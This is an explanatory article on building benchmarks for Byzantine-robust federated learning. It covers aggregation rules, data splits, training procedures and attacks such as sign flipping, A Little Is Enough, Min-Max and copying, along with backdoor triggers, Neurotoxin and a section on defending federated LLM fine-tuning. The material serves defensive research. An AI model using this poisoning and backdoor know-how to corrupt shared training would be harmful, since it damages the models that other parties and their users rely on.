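# Designing benchmarks for Byzantine-robust distributed learning

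## What a robustness benchmark measures

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties. These parties, or agents, keep their data and exchange only changes to the model. Many papers call them "clients" or "workers", and call the method "federated learning" when the data never leave their owners. Google uses it for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard and WeBank uses it to predict credit risk, according to *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025). The method also suits hospitals, since the law often forbids them to pool patient records.

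In distributed learning, whoever combines the agents' contributions cannot inspect the data behind them, so a faulty or hostile agent can send anything. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026), a study of small hospital networks, lists hardware faults, miscalibrated imaging equipment, label-mapping errors and compromised machines as possible causes of bad contributions. The learning literature calls such arbitrary failures "Byzantine", a term it took from distributed computing. A robustness benchmark simulates a group of agents. Its designer decides which agents behave and which attack, runs the training, and measures how good the resulting model is.

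### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, usually with one trusted server in the middle. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, set out a version that much later work follows:

1. The server sends the current parameter vector θ to all n agents.
2. Each honest agent computes the gradient of its loss on its own data, usually on a small random batch, and sends the result as its update. A Byzantine agent sends any vector it likes.
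3. The server applies an aggregation rule F to the n updates and obtains a single vector, R = F(x₁, …, xₙ).
4. The server moves the model: θ ← θ − γR, where γ is the learning rate.

In federated averaging, a common alternative, each agent trains the model locally for several steps and sends the difference between its new parameters and the ones it received. The server then adds the aggregate instead of subtracting it.

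An agent is honest if it follows the procedure on its own data, even if that data is scarce or odd. A Byzantine agent can behave arbitrarily. In the model of Blanchard and colleagues, the f Byzantine agents see every honest update, know the aggregation rule and coordinate, which is more than most real attackers could do. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since a defence that holds against such an adversary also holds against a broken scanner.

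### The honest loss

Let Lᵢ(θ) be the average loss of the model θ on agent i's data. If no agent misbehaves, the natural goal is the model that minimises the average of all n losses. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, call that goal "vacuous" once Byzantine agents take part. A Byzantine agent may have no data, and if it does have data, its updates need not depend on them. If f of the n agents are Byzantine, the attacker can therefore make up f of the losses in the average. A made-up loss that is steep enough, with its minimum in the wrong place, moves the minimum of the average there.

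The goal that replaces it is the average over the set H of the n − f honest agents:

L_H(θ) = (1/(n − f)) · Σ Lᵢ(θ), with the sum over i in H.

Allouah and colleagues define an algorithm as (f, ε)-resilient if, despite f Byzantine agents of unknown identity, it outputs a model whose loss on the honest agents' data is within ε of the lowest possible value. No algorithm can guarantee this in general when half or more of the agents are Byzantine, and differences between the honest agents' data lower that limit further.

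The server cannot compute the honest loss L_H because it does not know which agents are honest. The designer of a simulated benchmark assigns the roles and so can compute it, which is much of the reason for simulating. Most published benchmarks instead report accuracy on held-out test data, which is a harmless substitute as long as the test data resemble the honest agents' data.

### Aggregation rules

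The default rule is the mean, (1/n) Σ xᵢ, sometimes with each agent weighted by the size of its data set. Blanchard and colleagues prove that a single Byzantine agent can make the server output any vector U by sending nU minus the sum of the other updates, so that everything except U cancels. The same approach works against any fixed weighted sum that gives the attacker some weight, so a robust rule cannot be a linear combination.

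The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. The median takes the middle of the n values that the agents propose for a parameter. The trimmed mean sorts those values, drops the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the remaining n − 2f.

Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to the n − f − 2 updates closest to it, and outputs the update with the lowest score. It leaves out the more distant updates because two colluding agents can defeat a rule that sums the squared distances to all the others. One sends an update so remote that it pulls the average of all the updates away from the honest group, and the other sends exactly that average, which minimises the sum. Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, often with m = n − f. Practitioners have preferred it to Krum for years, but it had no proof of robustness until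 Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) supplied one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

Bulyan combines selection with trimming. As *FedGraM* (2025) describes it, the server runs a base rule such as Krum repeatedly, each time moving one update into a selected set, until the set holds n − 2f updates. For each parameter, the server then averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median.

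The geometric median is the point y that minimises Σ ‖xᵢ − y‖, and it need not coincide with any update. The distances enter unsquared, which keeps one remote update from dominating the sum. It has no closed formula, so software approximates it by iteration. Centered clipping starts from a reference point v and moves it by the average difference between the updates and v, after shortening every difference longer than a radius τ:

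v ← v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖).

One agent can shift v by at most τ/n per step, however large its update is. The designer has to choose τ, whereas the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan need an assumed value of f.

The same name can refer to different aggregation rules. Malkani uses "GeoMed" for the geometric median, while *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (2025) uses it for the medoid, the one update closest to all the rest. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of Krum that ignores the f farthest updates, where the original ignores f + 1. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) makes the same change to Multi-Krum, which raises its tolerance from f < (n − 2)/2 to f < n/2. The Bulyan in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine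 Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) selects n − 2f − 2 updates, two fewer than the version above. A results table that lists only "Bulyan" does not give a reader enough information to repeat the run.

Group size also matters because Krum and Bulyan each require a minimum number of agents. Malkani applies the conditions n ≥ 2f + 3 for Krum and n ≥ 4f + 3 for Bulyan, where n is the number of agents and f is the number of attackers. With one attacker, Krum requires at least five agents and Bulyan at least seven.

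### Pre-aggregation steps

When honest updates differ widely, a robust rule can treat an honest agent's unusual update as an attack. Pre-aggregation steps transform the updates before the rule combines them, mostly to bring the honest ones closer together.

Clipping scales down any update whose length exceeds a threshold, without changing its direction. This limits the effect of large updates but doesn't stop small malicious ones. Bucketing randomly shuffles the updates into groups of size s, averages each group and passes the averages to the aggregation rule. The averages vary less than the individual updates, but one attacker contaminates its whole bucket, so with n agents and f attackers, the number of buckets, n/s, must exceed 2f. Malkani points out that with four agents, no bucket size of two or more satisfies this, even for one attacker.

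Allouah and colleagues introduced nearest-neighbour mixing, a deterministic method, in *Fixing by Mixing*. It replaces each update xᵢ with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including xᵢ itself. An honest update surrounded by honest neighbours ends up close to the honest mean.

### A worked example

*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmarking library of the same name, gives a small example. Three honest agents send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), so the honest mean is (4, 5, 6). One attacker sends the negated mean, (−4, −5, −6). Plain averaging over all four vectors gives (2, 2.5, 3). The trimmed mean with f = 1 drops the smallest and largest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. In the first coordinate, it drops −4 and 7 and averages 1 and 4 to get 2.5. The full output is (2.5, 3.5, 4.5), which is closer to the honest mean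 than the plain average is, but still wrong because the rule drops the largest honest value in each coordinate along with the attacker's.

The table adds two defences and a second attacker, who sends the inconspicuous vector (0, 1, 2). The added entries follow from the definitions above. The table uses the version of Krum from *Fixing by Mixing* because four agents are too few for the original's guarantee.

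| Defence | Output when the attacker sends (−4, −5, −6) | Distance from honest mean | Output when the attacker sends (0, 1, 2) | Distance from honest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (2, 2.5, 3) | 4.39 | (3, 4, 5) | 1.73 |
| Trimmed mean, f = 1 | (2.5, 3.5, 4.5) | 2.60 | (2.5, 3.5, 4.5) | 2.60 |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing, then trimmed mean | (4, 5, 6) | 0 | (2.83, 3.83, 4.83) | 2.02 |
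| Krum, ignoring the f farthest | (4, 5, 6) | 0 | (1, 2, 3) | 5.20 |

Krum is perfect against one attacker and worst of all against the other. The plain mean has no defence, yet it does best in the right-hand columns. It is still not robust, because an attacker who sends (−12, −15, −18) reduces it to zero, and larger numbers can push it arbitrarily far. The first coordinate of the trimmed mean stays between 2.5 and 5.5 whatever the fourth agent sends. Robustness is a bound on the error over all attacks, so a test with one attack can fail to measure it.

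*Fixing by Mixing* defines a rule as (f, κ)-robust if the squared distance between its output and the honest mean never exceeds κ times the average squared distance of the honest updates from that mean. In the example, that average is 18 and the squared error of the trimmed mean is 6.75, a ratio of 0.375. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.5 for four agents and one attacker, so some other set of updates must give the trimmed mean a higher ratio. For instance, if updates are single numbers, the honest agents could send 0, 0 and 3 while the attacker sends 0, the same update as two of the honest agents. The trimmed mean is then 0, the honest mean is 1, and the ratio is exactly 0.5.

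Proofs of this kind cover every attack, but they can be too loose to guide a choice between defences. For 17 agents with f = 4, the coefficient that Allouah and colleagues prove for Krum is about 8.7, while their general bound for Krum after nearest-neighbour mixing works out to about 23.8. There would be no reason, from these bounds alone, to add the mixing step. But in their experiments on the MNIST handwritten digits, with the same 17 agents and 4 attackers, mixing raised Krum's accuracy from 10.19% to 78.30% under one attack. A benchmark can show such a gain where the proof cannot, but only for the attacks tested.

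### Untargeted attacks and backdoors

The attackers in the example want the aggregate to be wrong in general. Khan and colleagues call this an untargeted attack, meaning one that lowers accuracy on all test inputs. A targeted attack lowers accuracy on particular inputs. The best-known kind is the backdoor, which makes the model misclassify only inputs that carry a trigger, such as a small patch of altered pixels.

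Overall accuracy is nearly useless for detecting a backdoor, because a model with one can score as well as a clean model on ordinary test data. Researchers instead measure attack success, the share of triggered inputs that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class. *LiBRA* (2026) compares aggregation rules this way, using triggers of one and nine pixels. It also counts the rounds in which a selection rule admitted an adversary's update. Bulyan admitted one in 24 of 90 rounds under the one-pixel trigger and in none under label flipping, where the attackers train on wrong labels.

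Benchmarks built on the honest loss measure untargeted attacks, so a good score on one is no evidence of safety from backdoors. Khan and colleagues judge targeted attacks "much weaker" than untargeted ones because they affect only a subset of inputs. That is fair if damage means average loss, but average loss is a poor measure of harm, since the affected inputs may be the ones somebody cares about.

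### The designer's decisions and the form of a result

Everything the example took for granted, a benchmark designer has to choose. The choices depend on one another and are best made in this order:

1. The learning task: data set, model and training procedure, including the number of rounds.
2. The division of the data among the honest agents.
3. The mix of agents: n, f, which agents are Byzantine, how much weight each carries, and the value of f that the defence assumes.
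4. The attacks, and how far the attacker may tune them to the defence.
5. The comparison runs, the tuning of each rule's own settings, and the number of random seeds.
6. The scores, and the way of combining them.

The number of training runs grows quickly as a benchmark tests more settings. The sample configuration that González and colleagues print compares two rules, the median and the trimmed mean, both after clipping, for one small network on MNIST, an easy data set. It needs 144 runs to cover one to four attackers among 10 honest agents, three degrees of similarity between the agents' data, two attacks and three seeds.

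A result from such a grid applies to one rule, with its settings and any pre-aggregation step, under one task, one data split, one mix of agents and one suite of attacks. Claims that omit these conditions tend to fail. In a comparison in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026), for example, whether a geometric-median method or the coordinate-wise median is more robust depends on the attack. The geometric-median method scores above 90% under five attacks but only 9.15% under a sixth, where the coordinate-wise median scores 75.67%. Under inner product manipulation, an attack that sends a reversed and rescaled copy of the honest mean, the geometric-median method does better, scoring 90.91% against 52.77% for the median, whose runs also varied widely.

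The same goes for claims about pre-aggregation. In the experiments of *Fixing by Mixing*, mixing rescued Krum under the attack A Little Is Enough, which hides its updates within the natural spread of the honest ones. Under the same attack, with the same agents and data, mixing lowered the accuracy of the geometric median from 92.01% to 81.26%.

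## Choosing the learning task and the training procedure

A high score under attack is evidence for a defence only if the attack does serious damage when the server simply averages the updates, and the model can learn the task when nobody attacks. If a defence and plain averaging both reach 95% on handwritten digits under the same attack, the defence has contributed nothing. A defence that reaches only 40% on a harder data set has still lost almost nothing to the attackers if attack-free training reaches 42%.

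### A check to run before testing any defence

A designer can check both conditions with plain averaging alone:

1. Score the model before training. A network with random weights does about as well as guessing, which is 10% with ten equally common classes. A pretrained model may start much higher.
2. Train with plain averaging on the n − f honest agents alone. The score should end far above the starting score and should level off before the last round.
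3. Add the f Byzantine agents and repeat the training under each attack in the suite, still with plain averaging. Under at least one attack, the score should fall most of the way back to the starting score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with several random seeds. The gap between the two scores should be several times the spread across seeds.

Step 2 leaves out the Byzantine agents because it is meant to measure the honest loss. It also needs enough rounds. If training stops early, a defence that only slows learning looks the same as one that lets the attackers influence the model.

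Any task passes step 3 if the attack is one agent sending enormous vectors, because that ruins plain averaging on every task. The robust rules of the previous section all limit such vectors, so this attack cannot distinguish between them. The designer therefore has to run the check with the attacks that the benchmark will use. Attacks that plain averaging withstands still belong in the suite, because they can show that a defence does worse than no defence, as Krum did in the worked example.

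The outcome also depends on the number of attackers. Khan and colleagues trained a small language model on text from StackOverflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with each user as an agent. Byzantine agents badly degraded the performance of plain averaging when they made up 20% of the total, but did not degrade it at all below 5%, so at that level the task could not have shown any defence to be useful.

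Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, included plain averaging in a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences. On the MNIST digits, plain averaging had a mean score of 62.4% over eight attacks that manipulate updates. That is better than the trimmed mean (59.1%), Krum (58.4%) and Bulyan (56.4%), but worse than the coordinate-wise median (72.5%). Without the figure for plain averaging, a reader might take the trimmed mean's 59.1% for a partial success.

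### Problems with a known optimum

The tasks that need the least compute are problems whose answer the designer can calculate. In mean estimation, agent i holds a vector aᵢ and has the loss Lᵢ(θ) = ½‖θ − aᵢ‖². The honest loss is then ½‖θ − ā‖² plus a constant, where ā is the mean of the honest agents' vectors. The optimum is ā, so ½‖θ − ā‖² is the excess loss that the definition of resilience limits.

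Agent i's gradient is θ − aᵢ. Suppose each attacker behaves as if it held some fixed vector, and the aggregation rule F shifts and changes sign with its inputs, as the median, trimmed mean, geometric median and Krum do. The aggregate gradient is then θ − F(a₁, …, aₙ), so training with a suitable learning rate converges to F(a₁, …, aₙ), the result of aggregating the vectors once. The worked example in the previous section is a problem of this kind. Against the first attacker, training with the trimmed mean ends 2.60 from the honest mean, an excess loss of 3.375.

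Mean estimation therefore tests the rule but hardly tests the training. Least squares tests more. Agent i holds a matrix Xᵢ of m inputs and a vector yᵢ of m targets, with the loss (1/2m)‖Xᵢθ − yᵢ‖². The honest optimum θ* solves a linear system, with both sums over the honest agents:

(Σ XᵢᵀXᵢ) θ* = Σ Xᵢᵀyᵢ.

Here the differences between honest gradients change as θ moves, so an error in one round affects how well the rule works in the next. Small problems of this kind run in seconds, so a designer can vary n, f and the differences between agents in small steps, compare the results with proven bounds, and catch coding mistakes before the longer runs.

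These tasks usually miss increases in generalisation error. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's excess loss into optimisation error and generalisation error. Optimisation error is how far the loss on the honest agents' training data is above its minimum. Generalisation error is the loss on new data minus the loss on that training data. A task with a known training optimum measures only optimisation error. Earlier theory found that arbitrary updates were no worse for this error than poisoned training data.

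Boudou and colleagues prove that arbitrary updates can harm generalisation more than data poisoning does, at least for one robust rule and when a third or more of the agents are Byzantine. They built a synthetic problem with 15 agents and a single parameter to measure generalisation error. A tailored Byzantine attack produced a larger error than the worst-case data poisoning, even with few attackers. Synthetic tasks can therefore capture this damage, but only if the designer knows the distribution behind the data and evaluates the model on it.

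### One method on three tasks

Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L0, L1)-Smoothness*, tested the same training methods on a synthetic problem, an image task and a language task. Most proofs in the field assume a fixed limit on how fast gradients can change. (L0, L1)-smoothness lets that limit grow with the size of the gradient, which suits steeper losses. Their method rescales the aggregate to length one before each step, so a steep loss cannot cause a very large update. They compared it with ordinary momentum training at a constant and at a decaying learning rate. All three methods used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by one of three robust rules, with 20 agents, 3 of them Byzantine.

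The synthetic task was to minimise ‖x‖⁴ in ten dimensions, where the optimum is zero. The image task was MNIST with the data sorted by digit. For the language task, the agents trained a GPT of about 0.4 million parameters to predict the next character of Shakespeare. Performance on the language task is measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per character. Uniform guessing among the 65 characters gives a perplexity of 65.

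The table shows results under bit flipping, in which each attacker sends the negative of its own gradient. Each figure is the mean for one of the three rules.

| Task and measure | Constant learning rate | Decaying learning rate | Normalised steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, accuracy (higher is better) | 76.5–78.8% | 81.8% | 86.0–86.1% |
| ‖x‖⁴, final gradient norm (lower is better) | 14.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 84.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
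| Shakespeare, perplexity (lower is better) | 11.68 | 12.31 | 10.22–10.34 |

Normalised steps do best on every task. Of the two baselines, the decaying rate beats the constant rate on MNIST but loses to it on the other two tasks. The MNIST order is uncertain, since the constant-rate runs had a standard deviation of up to 11.7 points over three seeds. Even so, a benchmark with MNIST alone would have been misleading about the language task.

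The methods' final distances from the optimum differ less than their gradient norms do. At distance r from the optimum, the gradient of ‖x‖⁴ has norm 4r³, so a twelvefold difference in gradient norm corresponds to only a 2.3-fold difference in distance. Every run started 3.16 from the optimum and, based on the norms in the table, ended between about 0.012 and 0.028 from it. All three methods solved the problem accurately enough for most purposes, and the task ranks them by precision.

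Under the two other attacks on MNIST, all the methods performed similarly, scoring between roughly 88% and 96%. Bolatov and colleagues did not include plain averaging, so their results don't show whether these attacks would have broken it. Bit flipping might not have. If all agents computed the same gradient g, the average of 17 honest copies and 3 negated ones would be 0.7g, which is shorter than g but points in the same direction. Sorted data make the agents' gradients differ widely, however, so finding out would require running plain averaging under the attack.

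### Image classification

Most evidence about defences comes from experiments on images. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 defence papers from leading venues and recorded six choices in each: the data set, its division among agents, the training algorithm, the deployment scale, the attacks and the evaluation. They described a common mistake for each choice, such as splitting data evenly, using naive attacks or ignoring per-agent scores, and re-tested three defences to measure the effects of these mistakes. About 30% of the papers relied on MNIST, and only 20% used FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters that comes divided by writer.

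In their re-test across data sets, Khan and colleagues ran the trimmed mean with 20% attackers, who sent updates that opposed the sign of the average honest update. With federated averaging, accuracy on MNIST fell by less than 1%, although the paper elsewhere reports a fall from 98% to 96%. Accuracy fell further on the other data sets, by up to 50% on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes.

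They concluded that MNIST is "intrinsically robust", meaning that the task is too easy for the attack to matter. The comparison does not establish this, because a good defence would also produce a small loss. Only a run with plain averaging could separate the two explanations. In such runs by Zhang and colleagues, plain averaging did poorly on MNIST. It averaged 75.1% over their eight attacks even when all agents drew their data from the same distribution and trained for several local steps, which should favour it. Whether MNIST can distinguish good defences from poor ones depends on the attack, the data split and the training procedure.

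The complaint that success on MNIST does not carry over to harder tasks has better support. FLDetector, a defence that predicts each agent's next update from past ones and expels agents that deviate, caught every attacker on MNIST without a false alarm, even after Khan and colleagues added slight noise to the images or labels, but it caught none on FEMNIST. FedRecover, which repairs a model after an attack, restored accuracy on MNIST to 91%, one point below the original, but fell 11 points short of the original on FEMNIST and 19 points short on CIFAR-10. Khan and colleagues attribute these failures to the complexity of the tasks, but FEMNIST also has more varied agents, so its results don't isolate the effect of complexity.

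Attacks can do more harm on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, but training on it takes more computation. Zhang and colleagues used an 18-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a small five-layer one for MNIST. Without attacks, their accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the defences, was only 63.0% with uneven data and one gradient per round. A designer who sees such a score should check whether more rounds would raise it before blaming any defence for a low result.

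### Data divided by user

Some data sets record who produced each example, so the designer can make each person an agent. FEMNIST has 3,400 writers, 62 classes and 671,585 images. The StackOverflow set has 342,477 users and about 136 million examples. The agents then differ realistically in both what data they hold and how much. The designer cannot adjust those differences, however, so testing how a defence responds to more uneven data also requires an artificial split.

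Limited computing resources usually force a compromise. For FEMNIST, Khan and colleagues picked 300 writers at random and made 60 of them Byzantine, which lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy from 82% to 66%. On StackOverflow, they trained for 1,500 rounds with 50 users per round. Each user therefore takes part rarely, if at all, which rules out defences that need a regular history from each user, such as FLDetector and FedRecover. Even on a small task like MNIST, FedRecover needed about 200 GB to store the updates from 1,000 rounds.

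### Language models

The StackOverflow and Shakespeare models are small, and the agents train them from scratch. Fine-tuning a large pretrained model is a different task. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), agents fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 on the text collections AG News and Yahoo! Answers. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each chosen weight matrix. The correction is proportional to the product BA of two thin matrices, so agents send far fewer numbers and the server compares far fewer.

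Li and colleagues report that, compared with existing defences, theirs improved accuracy by 1.21%, lowered perplexity by 13.34%, and lowered semantic entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the meaning of its answers, by 44.08%. Accuracy alone would hardly have separated the defences, but the three percentages are not comparable with one another. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a 13.34% reduction means that the loss fell by only 0.14.

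The starting score in step 1 of the check matters a great deal with a pretrained model. If the model can already sort news by topic, a defence that rejects every update, including honest ones, will still score well.

The designer also has to decide what the aggregation rule receives, because averaging B and A separately is not the same as averaging the corrections BA. Suppose B and A are single numbers, and two honest agents send (B, A) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both agents propose a correction of 1, but the averages of B and A are both 0, and so is their product. Agents that start each round from the same B and A will rarely differ this much, but separate averaging can still lose part of the correction even without an attacker.

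According to Li and colleagues, no earlier work had specifically addressed Byzantine resilience in federated large language models. Bolatov and colleagues had already tested a tiny federated language model, so the claim is safest if limited to pretrained models of realistic size. Shared benchmarks are further behind. Zhang and colleagues cover 2,040 combinations of attack, defence, data set, training algorithm and data split, but the only data sets are MNIST and CIFAR-10.

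### FedSGD and FedAvg

The training procedure can change a result as much as the data set does. In FedSGD, the four-step procedure of the previous section, each agent computes one gradient per round. Federated averaging (FedAvg) usually needs far fewer rounds because of its local training. Khan and colleagues found that about 40% of the papers they surveyed used FedSGD, and they consider this a mistake because its slow convergence gives attackers more time.

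Khan and colleagues' main example is MNIST. The original test of FedRecover ran FedSGD for 2,000 rounds, and an attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues switched to FedAvg and reached 98% in 50 rounds, or 96% under the same attack. They also chose the FedAvg settings carefully, so the algorithm may not account for all of the improvement.

Longer training helps the attackers mainly where the loss is flat. Suppose they add the same error e to the aggregate in every round. If the honest gradients were zero, T rounds at learning rate γ would move the model by γT‖e‖. But the honest gradients pull the model back once it leaves the optimum. If the loss has curvature of at least μ everywhere, the two effects balance within a distance ‖e‖/μ of the optimum, and further rounds do no more harm.

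The bounds that Boudou and colleagues prove for generalisation error follow the same pattern. For convex losses, the bound is

2γC²T · (√κ + 1/((n − f)m)),

where C is the largest possible gradient length, m is the number of examples per honest agent and κ is a robustness coefficient much like the one in the previous section. For losses with curvature of at least μ, the factor 2γC²T becomes 2C²/μ, and the number of rounds drops out. In the convex bound, γ and T appear only as a product, so 50 rounds of long steps can carry the same risk as 2,000 rounds of short ones. The bounds cover gradient descent with one gradient per round, so they do not settle the comparison with FedAvg.

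Zhang and colleagues compared FedSGD with FedOpt, a generalisation of FedAvg in which the server multiplies the average change by its own learning rate. They found that attacks on the updates were stronger under FedSGD, and suggest that taking several local steps makes honest updates less variable. Their MNIST accuracies, averaged over the defences, show to what extent this is true. "IID" means that all agents' data are drawn independently from the same distribution. Min-Max is an attack that sends an update as far as possible from the honest mean, while keeping its distance from every honest update no greater than the largest distance between any two honest updates.

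| Attack | FedSGD, IID | FedOpt, IID | FedSGD, uneven | FedOpt, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 98.5% | 93.7% | 91.4% |
| Sign flipping | 51.5% | 81.4% | 42.3% | 56.6% |
| A Little Is Enough | 88.7% | 53.1% | 31.6% | 56.8% |
| Min-Max | 87.2% | 91.4% | 27.6% | 35.2% |

Sign flipping fits the rule well. The A Little Is Enough attack does the opposite on IID data, where FedOpt loses 45 points and FedSGD loses 8. Backdoors also tend to be stronger with local training. Neurotoxin, which hides a backdoor in parameters that honest agents rarely change, succeeded on 15.2% of triggered inputs under FedSGD and 74.6% under FedOpt, again on MNIST with IID data.

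Detection can also suffer from the switch to FedAvg. Khan and colleagues tailored an attack to FLDetector and ran it on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, with 20% of the agents attacking. The detector missed 30% of the attackers under FedSGD and all of them under FedAvg. However, it also expelled 62% of the honest agents under FedSGD, compared with 6% under FedAvg. A benchmark that uses only FedAvg, as their advice implies, would therefore make some attacks look weaker than under FedSGD and others stronger.

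It is safer to run both algorithms, give each enough rounds for its attack-free accuracy to level off, and record accuracy throughout. If their accuracy under attack differs when their attack-free accuracy is equal, the number of rounds or the local training is a likely cause. If it differs only at equal round numbers, FedSGD may not have finished learning. Momentum should be the same in both because it also affects robustness. In tests by Bolatov and colleagues on MNIST under bit flipping, values between 0.9 and 0.99 consistently worked better than lower ones.

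## Dividing the data among honest agents

After choosing the task, the designer decides which honest agent holds which examples. If all agents draw from the same distribution (IID data), their updates differ only through sampling, and larger batches bring them closer together. If the agents hold different kinds of data, their updates differ at any batch size. This heterogeneity weakens robust rules because they discount updates that lie far from the rest. About half of the 50 defence papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed used IID data, the easier case.

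### Honest outliers and hidden attackers

A robust aggregation rule can fail when agents hold different data, even if every agent is honest. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, show this with agents that each hold a single number. If 11 agents hold −1 and 10 hold +1, the mean is about −0.05, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all output −1, ignoring the 10 agents that hold +1.

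Karimireddy and colleagues found the same failure on MNIST with 20 honest agents and no attackers. They gave each class only a fraction as many examples as the one before. In a second experiment, on balanced data, 5 of 25 agents were Byzantine, and all 5 copied the updates of one honest agent. The table gives the test accuracies.

| Rule | No attackers, IID | No attackers, uneven | Copying attackers, IID | Copying attackers, uneven |
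|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.79% | 98.75% | 93.20% | 92.73% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% | 90.36% | 37.33% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% | 90.80% | 64.27% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% | 92.92% | 78.93% |
| Centered clipping | 98.78% | 98.78% | 93.16% | 91.53% |

According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the aggregation rules whose accuracy fell below 90% without attackers produced models that had learned only the two or three most common classes. Such a model can reach 80% accuracy or more only if the same classes dominate the test data, so overall accuracy understates the damage.

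In the copying attack, each copy is a valid honest update, so the server has no grounds for rejecting it. The attack barely harms the plain mean, because it only raises one agent's weight from 1/20 to 6/25. It badly harms Krum and the median on uneven data, where the copies create a false majority.

The spread of honest updates can also be lopsided. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, divided CIFAR-10 unevenly among 100 agents, trained for 200 rounds of FedAvg without an attack, and plotted the honest updates from six random rounds. The densest group of updates lay away from the overall average. Liu and colleagues call this "gradient skew" and saw it on other data sets too.

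Skew matters because robust rules favour dense groups. Suppose seven of ten honest agents send 0 and the other three send 10, so the honest mean is 3. A trimmed mean with an assumed f of 3 drops the three largest values, all from the honest minority, and outputs 0. An attacker who also sends 0 looks more typical than the three agents whose data is most needed to train the model.

The evidence for skew in real training comes mainly from two-dimensional plots made with locally linear embedding, which is designed to preserve which updates are neighbours but can distort longer distances. A designer can measure skew directly by dividing the distance between the mean and coordinate-wise median of the honest updates by the typical distance of an honest update from that mean.

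### Dirichlet splits

The Dirichlet distribution generates random shares that add up to 1. Its parameter α controls how equal the shares are: a large α makes them nearly equal, while a small one gives almost everything to a few. Designers use it in two ways. One is to draw shares for each agent:

1. For each honest agent, draw one share per class from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α.
2. Fill the agent's quota of examples according to those shares.

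The other is to draw shares for each class:

1. For each class, draw one share per honest agent from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α.
2. Divide the examples of that class among the agents according to those shares.

Drawing by agent gives every agent the same amount of data, but a class can run out of examples. Drawing by class uses each example exactly once, but the agents end up with very different amounts. If the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 are split this way among 100 agents, each agent gets 500 images on average, with a standard deviation of about 470 at α = 0.1 and 220 at α = 0.5. Some software redraws the split until every agent has a minimum number of examples, and a benchmark should state that minimum. Unequal amounts also affect the result if the server weights agents by data size.

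The parameter α means little by itself, but a short calculation turns it into a number of classes. Let p₁, …, p₁₀ be an agent's shares of ten classes. The sum of their squares is the chance that two random examples from the agent have the same class. It is 1 if the agent has one class and 0.1 if it has ten equally common ones, so its reciprocal serves as an effective number of classes. Under the Dirichlet distribution, each share satisfies

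E[pₖ²] = α(α + 1) / (10α(10α + 1)).

Adding up the ten classes gives

E[Σ pₖ²] = (α + 1)/(10α + 1).

At α = 0.1, the expected sum is 1.1/2 = 0.55, which gives about 1.8 effective classes. At α = 0.5, it is 1.5/6 = 0.25, which gives 4, and at α = 10, it is 11/101, which gives about 9. Individual agents vary around these values. The formula is exact when shares are drawn by agent and nearly right when they are drawn by class if there are many agents.

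Some implementations treat α as a total and divide it among the classes, so that each of ten equally common classes gets α/10. Setting α = 0.5 then gives an effective number of classes of about 1.4 instead of 4. Two papers that both report "Dirichlet, α = 0.5" may therefore contain results for very different problems.

### Similarity, Fang and shard splits

The γ-similarity split mixes random data with sorted data:

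1. Choose a share γ of all examples at random and deal them out equally among the honest agents.
2. Sort the remaining examples by label.
3. Cut the sorted list into equal blocks, one per honest agent, and hand them out.

With ten equally common classes and ten honest agents, γ = 0 gives each agent exactly one class, and γ = 1 gives IID data. The meaning of γ depends on the number of agents, because with five agents γ = 0 gives each agent two classes, which is a milder test.

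The Fang split takes its name from the first author of an early paper on attacks. It sorts agents into groups and has a bias parameter b:

1. Divide the agents at random into as many groups as there are classes, C, and match each group with one class.
2. Send each example to the group for its class with probability b, and to each other group with probability (1 − b)/(C − 1).
3. Within each group, deal out the examples evenly at random.

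Khan and colleagues print b/(C − 1) for each of the other groups, but the probabilities across all groups would then add up to 2b instead of 1. The corrected value, (1 − b)/(C − 1), fits their observation that ten classes with b = 0.1 give almost IID data.

An older scheme, the shard split, sorts all examples by label, cuts them into many small blocks and gives each agent a few blocks at random, often two. This limits fairly tightly how many classes each agent can hold, but intermediate degrees of mixing can be set only by changing the number of blocks.

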